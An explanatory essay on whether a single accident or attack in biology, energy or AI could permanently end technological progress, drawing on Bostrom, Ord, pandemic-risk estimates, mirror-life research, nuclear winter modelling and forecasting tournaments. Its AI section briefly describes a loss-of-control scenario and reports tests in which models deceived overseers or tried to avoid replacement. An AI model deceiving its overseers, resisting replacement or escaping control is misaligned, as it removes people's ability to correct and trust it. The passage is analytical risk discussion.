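# Whether one catastrophe could end technological progress, and what follows for safety in biology, energy and AI

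## What it would mean for technological progress to end

Technological progress is the build-up of knowledge, tools and methods that lets each generation make and do more than the last. Over the last few centuries it has made life longer and more comfortable. It has also created hazards, from exploding boilers to nuclear weapons, but most of the resulting disasters killed people and cost money while doing little to slow progress. Some writers argue that a future accident or act of misuse in biology, energy technology or artificial intelligence (AI) could be large enough to undo decades of gains or stop progress for good.

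The argument has two steps, which usually appear separately. The first is a prediction that one event could end technological progress. *Towards a philosophy of safety*, a draft essay, comes close to this when it warns that genetic engineering or AI "may present existential threats to the human race", and it treats such risks as the best argument against heedless progress. The second step is a demand that every field able to cause such an event meet safety requirements beforehand. The Roots of Progress, the blog that published the finished essay, makes the milder claim that safety is part of progress.

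The prediction that one catastrophe could end technological progress does not by itself justify the demand for safety in biology, energy and AI. Safety rules might prevent more progress than they protect, or nearly all the danger might come from one field. The argument usually also relies on a claim about learning from accidents. Engineers made boilers safe largely by studying the ones that burst, and that method requires survivors who still have an industry in which to apply the lesson. The strength of the case for safety therefore depends on what kind of ending is predicted.

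### Five outcomes

The mildest outcome is a setback, in which the world loses output, lives or knowledge but progress later resumes. The Second World War was a global setback. An industry stall is narrower but can last longer. One technology stops growing for decades while others continue, as happened to nuclear power in several countries. Civilisational collapse is the loss of industry and organised states over most of the world, and it has no historical precedent. If industry comes back, a collapse is a very long setback.

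If industry never comes back, the collapse is unrecoverable. Humanity could also stagnate permanently without collapsing. People would survive, perhaps in comfort, but technology would never again advance much. Both outcomes leave people alive but end further progress, so they belong at the same level of severity, below only extinction.

The most important line on this scale, between what people recover from and what they do not, goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal, and would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Both world wars and the Black Death were endurable, and so would be a worldwide dark age, provided it passed. He divided existential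 risks into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (human life goes on but can never develop much further), and "shrieks" and "whimpers", two kinds of advanced future that realise little of what people value. If progress ended for good but people survived, that would be a crunch. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs and gave them little space, but added that a marked slowdown in technology would be a reason to look at them again.

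A decade later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced these labels with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. He now measured outcomes against "technological maturity", meaning productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. Permanent stagnation covers every future in which humanity survives but never reaches that level. This is broader than the ordinary sense of the phrase, because it includes a civilisation that advances for another thousand years and then gets stuck halfway.

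Bostrom described three ways technological progress could end and found difficulties with each. The first, unrecovered collapse, requires a reason why nobody rebuilds. Perhaps the disaster permanently destroys a critical resource, or someone discovers a cheap means of mass destruction that people cannot unlearn. The second, a plateau, requires something like a stable world regime that blocks change. The third, recurrent collapse, is an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. It requires a cause strong enough to topple civilisation every time but too weak to kill everyone, and the chance of staying in the cycle falls with each repetition.

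In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) groups existential catastrophes under three headings, which are extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, the last being a world with civilisation intact "but locked into a terrible form". When the Los Angeles Review of Books asked him for cases short of extinction, he began with a catastrophe that both collapses civilisation and ruins the environment, which partly provides the explanation Bostrom asked for. Ord's scheme overlaps heavily with Bostrom's, but they differ on a comfortable society that simply stops inventing. Bostrom's definition counts this as an existential catastrophe, while under Ord's headings one would first have to argue that it was a dystopia.

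Both philosophers rank outcomes by the future they destroy, which can look callous about the present. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so put mass suffering across the planet in a lesser class. The objection has weight against anyone who uses the ranking to decide which disasters deserve attention. The ranking still works as a measure of what happens to technology, as long as nobody reads it as a measure of suffering, since a collapse followed by recovery could easily kill more people than permanent stagnation would.

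A thought experiment that Bostrom takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how far the two rankings can differ. The three outcomes are peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest gap between peace and the first war. Parfit saw it between the two wars, because the surviving 1% could still have nearly all of human history ahead of them. His ranking depends on the survivors rebuilding. If they never did, the loss from the 99% war would be much closer to the loss from extinction, which is why the odds of recovery matter so much to the argument.

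### Delay and halt in numbers

Suppose world output would otherwise grow by 2% a year. An event that sets output back 20 years leaves it at 1/1.02²⁰, or about 67%, of what it would have been, and the 33% gap persists even though output keeps growing. If growth stops permanently, the gap widens every year, and after *t* years output is 1/1.02ᵗ of what it would have been.

| Output as a share of the uninterrupted path | After 20 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
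|---|---|---|---|
| Setback that costs 20 years of growth | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Stall of an industry that supplied a tenth of all growth | 96% | 82% | 68% |
| Collapse that costs 200 years of growth, then regrowth at 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Permanent halt at today's level | 67% | 14% | 2% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are illustrative. The stall row is pessimistic because it assumes that no other technology ever makes up for the lost progress, while the collapse row optimistically assumes a sudden fall followed immediately by regrowth.

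In the table, the collapse looks worse than the halt for the first two centuries, and the halt looks worse after that. At year 20 the setback and the halt are level. If the setback took the form of two decades without growth, people living through it could not tell from output alone which of the two they were in. A claim that progress has ended is therefore always partly a forecast. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes the general point about definitions that depend on how much of the future an event actually destroys. Nobody can be sure at the time that such a loss has happened, because a dictatorship that seems permanent may turn out to be short.

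The arithmetic also assumes that 2% growth could continue indefinitely. If technology has a ceiling, as Bostrom's idea of maturity implies, a delayed civilisation eventually reaches the same ceiling and the 33% gap closes, which is why Bostrom can call a delay of several million years "brief". It would not be brief for the people living through it, and a reader who cares mainly about the next few generations will see much less difference between the setback and the halt than Bostrom does.

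### What ordinary recovery looks like

Wartime bombing gives some of the clearest evidence on recovery from sudden destruction. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), by the economists Davis and Weinstein, studied 303 Japanese cities that had more than 30,000 people in 1925. American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War, destroying almost half of their structures, about 2.2 million buildings, and killing about 300,000 people.

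Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of the national population and tested whether the cities that lost the most share between 1940 and 1947 grew faster afterwards. To isolate the effect of the bombs, they used only the part of the wartime change that deaths and destroyed buildings per resident could predict. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the damage to a city's relative size was permanent, and −1 that it had vanished. They found −1.05 for growth up to 1960. After adjusting for each city's growth rate before the war, they found −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, which means the typical city was back on its pre-war path in under 20 years. Even Hiroshima, which lost more than a fifth of its people to the atomic bomb, returned to its earlier trend, though a little more slowly.

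This is impressive, but it is evidence only about setbacks. The test used each city's share of the population, so it would have shown no damage if every Japanese city had permanently shrunk by half. Most people also survived the destruction. Deaths averaged about 1% of residents in the 144 cities with casualties, and much of the lost population were refugees who could return home.

Japan's bombed cities also had help from places the bombs had missed. About 80% of the cities in the sample, with 37% of the urban population, were almost undamaged. Davis and Weinstein found that reconstruction money aimed at particular places did little, accounting for less than one percentage point of growth in the worst-hit cities. But their figure leaves out most food aid, income support and industrial subsidy, which went to the country as a whole. Japan could also buy machines and fuel from abroad, which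 no country could do after a worldwide collapse.

Conditions around a ruined city seem to have affected its recovery in Germany too. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes a 2004 study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, which found that West German cities recovered much as Japanese cities had, while East German cities followed a different pattern. Allied bombers had hit both halves of the country, but the economic and political systems that followed were very different, so physical damage alone is a poor guide to how a city recovers.

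### Destruction and reaction

Progress could end in two ways. One is destruction, in which the event itself removes the people, machines, knowledge or resources that industry needs. Bostrom worried in particular that a collapsed society might be unable to recover because its predecessors had already used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals, though he acknowledged that surviving records of how things worked would help.

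The other route is reaction, in which governments or publics decide to stop using factories and laboratories that still stand. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster* (2025), an essay urging early regulation, warns that mounting AI failures could bring on an "AI Winter" like the freeze on nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That would stall one industry, and the essay adds that Three Mile Island is to reopen in 2028 to supply Microsoft's data centres, so even the nuclear freeze was not permanent. To cause permanent stagnation, the reaction would have to reach every important technology in every country and never lapse. Bostrom's example is a religious or ecological movement that comes to rule the world and uses advanced surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow.

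History gives some reason to doubt that milder reactions could end technological progress. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviewed attempts to suppress technologies as different as margarine, encryption and biological weapons, and concluded that no ban had been watertight. But none of those bans followed a disaster that killed a large part of humanity.

However, Bostrom thought that a major disaster short of an existential one might finally persuade people to take the larger risks seriously. He also saw a danger in prevention, since a system able to watch everyone on Earth for dangerous research could itself become the regime that stops progress. This is a problem for the second step of the argument, because a badly designed safety requirement could start the reaction route without an accident.

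### What counts as a single failure

In a serious version of the claim, a "single failure" means one initiating event, such as a leak, an attack or a mistaken launch. That event usually has to get past several safeguards before it becomes a catastrophe. For example, a virus that escapes from a laboratory must infect someone, go unnoticed by the laboratory's health checks, get past quarantine and spread faster than doctors can find a treatment. If four safeguards each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all four fail together one time in ten thousand. But if every failure has the same cause, such as a budget cut or a determined attacker that disables all four at once, they fail together one time in ten.

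Other systems have the opposite structure and stop when any one part stops. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, gives the formula for a system that needs all *n* of its components, where component *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ and the failures are independent:

P(system fails) = 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*ₙ)

If a system has a hundred components, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. In Manheim's example, a family farm once needed a blacksmith and draught animals, and could borrow from the neighbours in a bad year. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers that control its irrigation. Many farms share those suppliers, so a supplier's failure can affect all of them on the same day.

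From this Manheim proposes a very strong form of the claim, that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, fragility will grow until the possibility of a shock big enough for complete collapse "approaches certainty". He offers it as a hypothesis and lists what would refute it, such as new technologies that favour robustness over efficiency in all the critical systems. Engineers have already built resilience into computer networks by planning for it. He also thinks the danger is probably not yet critical. He explains how one shock could spread widely but doesn't estimate how often one would, and a system that has failed may still be repairable.

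A single event may do its damage slowly. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out that the descent into extinction or unrecoverable collapse might take years after the catastrophe that sparked it. It also counts slower processes, such as climate change, as possible existential catastrophes. The single-failure claim does not cover such a process unless one event sets it off, however badly it ends.

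## Which accidents or attacks could be large enough

Most disasters stay close to where they start. A burst boiler wrecks one factory because nothing carries the damage to the next. A single event could end technological progress only if its damage reached most of the world before anyone could stop it, so the main question about any accident or attack is how its damage would spread.

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. While R stays below 1, an outbreak that starts with one person ends after about 1/(1 − R) cases on average, which is 2 cases if R is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs short of people to infect or people change their behaviour enough to bring R down. Roughly the same arithmetic applies to blackouts and computer worms, but not to radioactive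 material from a damaged reactor, because it cannot copy itself.

### Escaped and released pathogens

A laboratory escape becomes a global disaster only if the germ gets past every safeguard and kills a large share of those it infects. Past escapes fell short of this for different reasons. In 1979 anthrax spores drifted from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person. SARS, which escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, did pass between people, but health officials contained it after nine cases. An influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 spread around the world. Many virologists suspected that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial because it was almost identical to strains from around 1950. It was fairly mild, partly because most older people had already been exposed to related strains.

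In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risks in this chain for research that makes influenza viruses more transmissible. They multiplied an infection rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year, taken from American accident records, by a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a widespread outbreak. For each year that one laboratory did such work, they estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic and an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. The top figure assumes a virus that spreads like pandemic flu and kills about 60% of the people it infects, the death rate among recorded human cases of bird flu.

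The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had done this kind of research, replied in 2015 that records from ordinary laboratories did not apply to his, which had vaccinated staff and several extra layers of containment. He lowered the estimated risk for each safeguard and concluded that a virus would escape and spread less than once in 33 billion years. He was right that laboratories differ, but his figure holds only if the safeguards fail independently. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is instead based on only a handful of recorded infections, mostly with agents that behave differently from flu.

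Even the worst virus in their range would kill under a quarter of humanity. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in a few years, and Europe's states and crafts survived. A modern economy may cope less well with losing a quarter of its workers, so a pandemic of that size could conceivably cause civilisational collapse. But the historical evidence suggests that a terrible setback is more likely.

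An attacker can choose an agent that an accident would be unlikely to release, so an attack depends less on luck. The difficulty of the work has usually stopped attackers. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites a book in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle to bioweapons has been hands-on laboratory skill rather than access to materials. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s killed nobody. Many biosecurity researchers worry that AI will provide the skill that attackers have lacked.

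### Whether AI helps novices at the bench

The best direct test so far is a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone first took safety training and a four-hour introduction to using LLMs, but nobody taught them the laboratory work.

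The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) achieved. Chance could easily produce that difference. The LLM group did better at keeping human cells alive, with 69% succeeding against 55%, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that LLM help multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 (lower success with LLMs) to 2.62.

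The null result does not rule out a benefit from LLMs. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The hints of benefit are also inconclusive. Small gains at each step could in principle compound over a long project, but the estimated gain for finishing the whole core sequence was about 1.3-fold, no larger than for a single task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one LLM, which fits the idea that bench skill is hard to learn from text.

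The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants never joined the tasks into one project. But the trial may also understate the risk, since the models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn beginners into virologists, but it provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a later model.

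### Mirror life

The most alarming biological scenario is the creation of a mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning that they could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in many species of plants and animals, including people. Several of them had once hoped to build one, and most at first doubted the danger.

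Mirror bacteria would be built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those in ordinary bacteria. The argument that they could cause a catastrophe is unusually strong because this one property would weaken many defences together. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise them largely by the shapes of their molecules, and many antibiotics work only on molecules of the right handedness. Reversed handedness could disable all of these defences. It would also handicap the mirror bacteria, because they could not digest much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat. Scientists disagree mainly about which effect would be larger.

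Adamala and colleagues think that a mirror bacterium could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and that freedom from predators might make up for a poorer diet. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that such a bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* describes newer modelling in which natural cells outcompete mirror cells in the wild. If that is right, the chain of events leading to catastrophe would stop soon after an escape, although a microbe that does poorly in soil might still do well inside an animal that cannot fight it.

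Some predators might eat mirror bacteria anyway. According to slides from a US National Academies workshop on the subject, many single-celled predators are indiscriminate. Ciliates, for example, sweep food into a funnel regardless of its chirality.

The evidence on immunity is thinner than the warning's tone might suggest. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut up, a step that normally alerts the immune system, and that they do not reliably provoke antibodies. But nobody has tested a whole mirror cell, and the sugars on cell surfaces, which help the body recognize intruders, already vary in handedness between species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, that checking this should come next and would not be hard. The evidence on antibiotics is a little firmer. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations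 Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* found that antibiotics bind less strongly to mirror targets, though only in computer simulations.

Researchers can test several of these links without making a mirror bacterium. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction for microbiologists, suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror-image nutrients. The mismatch is symmetrical, so how well they grow would indicate how well a mirror bacterium would grow on natural nutrients.

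If the warning about mirror bacteria is right, their release is one of the few accidents that could end progress for good. People could not quarantine an ecosystem, and Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror antibiotics or resistant crops could protect only a fraction of what was at risk. The bacteria would infect crops and wild plants as well as people, reducing the food supply while people were falling ill, and they would still be in the soil when survivors tried to farm again. Civilisation would probably collapse, and humans could go extinct. But if natural microbes outcompete the mirror bacteria, the same accident might harm only a few people near the laboratory.

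Estimates of the timing also differ. Ireland gives 10 to 30 years on current trends. Zhu (2025) describes mirror organisms as "on the distant horizon" and notes disagreement about the risks, the benefits and whether to restrict research. In 2026 a University of Minnesota team reported a synthetic cell of ordinary chirality that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an opinion piece from researchers at the National University of Singapore, says this may mean there is less time to act than scientists first thought. It also acknowledges that many of the feared effects are extrapolations that nobody could confirm without creating a mirror organism.

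Because of that last difficulty, the usual way of learning safety does not work here. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Governments have moved fairly quickly for a hazard that does not exist yet. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible, and in July the United States barred federal funding for making it. But no binding worldwide ban exists, and The Straits Times notes that privately funded work escapes many of the funding rules.

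### Reactors, grids and nuclear war

Energy accidents show how much the scale of a disaster depends on how the harm spreads. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, is the worst reactor accident so far. It killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and a UN-backed assessment in 2005 projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. Other estimates run to tens of thousands. The authorities moved roughly 350,000 people from their homes. But the radioactive material thinned out as it travelled and has been decaying since. The plant's other reactors kept producing electricity, the last of them until 2000. A reactor accident can ruin a region, and its political effects can reach much further than its fallout, but its physical harm cannot threaten civilisation.

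A long failure of the electricity grid is more serious, because pumps, hospitals and payment systems all stop without power. The natural cause would be a solar storm, in which an eruption on the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives currents through power lines and the large transformers that connect them. In March 1989, a solar storm shut down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left some six million people without power for around nine hours. The Carrington storm of 1859 was stronger. The insurer Lloyd's estimated in 2013 that a repeat could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for between 16 days and two years.

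That range reflects a disagreement about whether a storm would burn out many large transformers. Each can take a year or more to replace, so losing many would cause a very long blackout. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the continent's grids, judged in a 2012 assessment that voltage would more likely collapse first, and that the resulting shutdown would spare most of the equipment. The frequency of such storms is also uncertain. The physicist Pete Riley estimated in 2012 that a storm on the Carrington scale had a 12% chance of occurring within a decade, while in 2019 Moriña and colleagues put the chance between 0.46% and 1.88%.

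Attackers have so far done much less damage to power grids than storms have. Hackers who broke into Ukrainian power companies in 2015 cut off about 225,000 customers, and operators restored the supply within hours by working the switches by hand. A nuclear weapon exploded high above a country could do far more damage, though using one might also start a nuclear war. A blackout of several months across a continent could kill a great many people, but it would probably not cause civilisational collapse unless it also stopped the undamaged parts of the world from sending transformers, fuel and food.

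Nuclear war belongs with energy only loosely, as a military use of the physics behind reactors, but it is the event in this group that could most plausibly bring down civilisation. The blasts would be confined to the targets, while smoke would cause global harm if burning cities sent enough soot into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. Sunlight would warm the soot and lift it higher, and the ground below would cool for years, an outcome known as nuclear winter.

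Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) modeled how six amounts of soot would affect climate, crops and fisheries. They concluded that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after a war between the United States and Russia, which they modeled as putting 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The estimates assume that countries stop trading food, which is plausible in such a war, but they allow for little adaptation by governments and farmers.

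The least certain step in this argument is how much soot would rise high enough to cool the climate. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a city fire in 2018 and found that most of the smoke stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and his co-workers replied that the simulation had burned a thinly built suburb, which held too little fuel for a firestorm. In 2020 a team at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the result depended heavily on the amount of fuel. The evidence from real fires is also mixed. Some scientists predicted wide climate effects from the burning oil wells of Kuwait in 1991, but the smoke stayed low. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 reached the stratosphere, rose further as the Sun warmed it, and stayed there for months.

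If the high soot estimates are right, a large nuclear war could cause civilisational collapse. In the model, humanity does not go extinct, but fewer than a quarter of people survive, with better prospects in countries such as Australia and Argentina. If the low estimates are right, the war would still kill hundreds of millions of people and wreck many of the most industrialised countries, but harvests would continue in much of the southern hemisphere.

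### Artificial intelligence

Software can spread in a way that a reactor can't. Anyone who obtains a program can copy it to thousands of machines in hours, and companies all over the world run the same few AI models.

People who misuse AI to cause mass harm mostly do so through some other technology. A biological weapon designed with AI's help would still have to infect people and get past quarantine, so an attack would tend to fail at the same steps as one planned without AI. Misuse of AI mainly lets more people attempt such attacks and makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

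Loss of control would be a path to catastrophe specific to AI. In the usual account, a system pursues an aim that its developers did not intend, they fail to notice or correct it, and the system gains enough access to computers, money or machinery that nobody can switch it off. It might then kill people on a huge scale, or keep control while most people stay alive, which could cause permanent stagnation. Researchers have seen parts of the early steps in tests, where models have deceived their overseers or tried to avoid being replaced, but the later steps remain conjecture.

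The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working for long periods without supervision. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. The report came out in February 2026, and developers have since released considerably more capable systems, so its judgement of what models could do is already dated.

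In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the usual account of AI catastrophe confuses capability with power. They write that even a very capable system would depend on people and institutions for access to anything important, and that organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous. On their view, ordinary controls such as audits and limited permissions would interrupt the steps leading to a catastrophe. This is persuasive for hospitals and power stations, which do buy cautiously, but less so for AI developers, who have strong commercial reasons to give their newest systems wide access early.

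In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025), of the research organisation RAND, examined how an AI system could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule extinction out, but they thought it would be immensely hard to achieve, partly because the AI would have to keep its own machines running without human maintenance. Civilisational collapse would be easier to cause than extinction, so their argument is less reassuring about the risk to technological progress.

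AI could also do great damage by accident if many important services relied on one model and it failed everywhere at once. Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Most services were back within days because technicians could delete one file by hand. Such a failure would be much more dangerous if people no longer knew how to do the system's work themselves, or if one failed service stopped others from restarting.

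### How failures cascade

The Italian blackout of 2003 became a standard example of systems that bring each other down, because the power stations relied on a communications network for control and that network ran on electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) used the blackout to study how failures in one network cause failures in the other, which then cause more in the first. A single network tends to degrade gradually as it loses parts, but the paired networks in the model held together up to a threshold and then collapsed suddenly, which would give little warning to engineers who watched only for gradual decline.

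Manheim cites this kind of analysis to support his claim that the spread of technology makes collapse more likely. He builds on Bostrom's image of humanity drawing inventions like balls from an urn, where a black ball is one that destroys the civilisation that draws it. Manheim adds that harmless inventions could accumulate until civilisation is fragile, even if no one draws a black ball. He gives two reasons why ordinary precautions may not prevent this. Designers protect systems against the faults they expect and cut any further spare capacity to save money, which leaves little margin for unforeseen faults. Automation is also steadily removing the people who have served as the backup for machines.

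Manheim accepts that either of two changes would undermine his hypothesis. Economic growth could produce more resources than people wanted to use, leaving plenty for spare capacity. Or engineers could become much better at finding hidden weaknesses, which they could then fix one at a time.

Another objection is that people adapt in a crisis, which network models usually leave out. In 2020 the coronavirus pandemic interrupted travel, factories and schools almost everywhere at once, and shortages followed. But managers found other suppliers, governments relaxed rules, and most countries kept their food, water and power running. This was a fairly mild test, since the disease spared most people of working age. A cascade is therefore most worrying when it worsens another disaster. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the population would be a setback, but it could become much worse if power stations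 were left without enough staff.

### Published probabilities

Forecasters have tried to estimate these risks, but they disagree widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament on risks over the rest of the century. According to Clancy, it recruited 170 people, half of them specialists in the subjects and half "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They debated in groups, read the opposing arguments and revised their answers over several rounds.

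*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the tournament's report by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, distinguishes the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years from extinction. Ord's figures in the table below come from *The Precipice* and cover roughly the next hundred years. They include unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction.

| Cause | A tenth of humanity dies by 2100: superforecasters | The same: experts | Extinction by 2100: superforecasters | The same: experts | Existential catastrophe: Ord |
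|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% | 17% |

None of these columns measures the end of technological progress. The death of a tenth of humanity would probably set progress back rather than end it, and the extinction columns leave out permanent stagnation. Ord's column comes closest, but it is one person's judgement, offered as a rough guide to the size of each risk. Both groups in the tournament think nuclear war is much more likely to kill a tenth of people than to kill everyone. They disagree most about engineered pathogens, where the experts' figure for extinction is a hundred times the superforecasters'.

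Clancy also reports the two groups' forecasts for a smaller pandemic, in which an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity. The superforecasters gave 0.25% by 2030, 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, and the experts gave 1.22%, 8% and 10.25%. Dividing the increase between dates by the number of years gives a rough annual risk. Between 2030 and 2050 it is about 0.06% for the superforecasters and 0.35% for the experts, but after 2050 it is about 0.05% for both. This suggests that nearly all the disagreement is about the next few decades, though the calculation is crude because the median answers for different dates may come from different people.

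When the institute checked the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so that July. Accuracy on these short-term questions did not show whose long-term fears were better founded.

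In a separate 2025 study, the institute also asked biosecurity experts to estimate the risk of an epidemic of human origin that killed more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a model already had. But forecasters have overestimated how well high test scores would translate into laboratory skill. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, they expected 27% of the novices with LLMs to finish the core tasks, and 5% did.

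### Why survival so far is weak evidence

The fact that no such catastrophe has happened is good evidence against high estimates of the risk, but only for natural hazards. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. If it were higher, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long.

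The record for technological hazards is far shorter. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. If the annual risk of a civilisation-ending nuclear war had been 1% throughout, the chance of avoiding one would have been 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%, so our survival is only weak evidence against a risk that large. The record for engineered pathogens and advanced AI is only a few years long, and there is none for mirror life.

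Some philosophers think observer selection makes the record even weaker evidence, because nobody could look back on a history in which everyone had died. Suppose the annual risk of extinction since 1945 was either 0.1% or 3%, and that both seemed equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving 80 years is 92% in the first case and 9% in the second, so ordinary reasoning cuts the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 9%. But anyone alive to do the calculation will find that humanity survived, whichever risk was real. If that makes survival uninformative, the probability stays at 50%. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it leads people to underestimate such risks.

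Others reject the argument, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, who holds in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that survival should count as evidence in the ordinary way. In an older thought experiment by John Leslie, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have noticed his own death, but he would still be foolish to conclude that his survival needed no explanation. By the same reasoning, people who have survived a risk for 80 years have some reason to think it was low.

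The dispute matters less for events that leave witnesses. If a war or pandemic had killed a tenth of humanity since 1945, billions of people would remember it, so its absence is evidence that such events are uncommon. Near misses leave witnesses too. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine being harassed by American warships reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

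## Whether industrial civilisation would recover from a collapse

A nuclear winter or an engineered plague might bring down industry and organised states over most of the world but leave millions of people alive. Technological progress would then end only if their descendants failed to rebuild. A worldwide collapse has no precedent, so researchers cannot estimate the chance of recovery from past cases. They have instead asked what a recovery would need and whether the survivors would have it.

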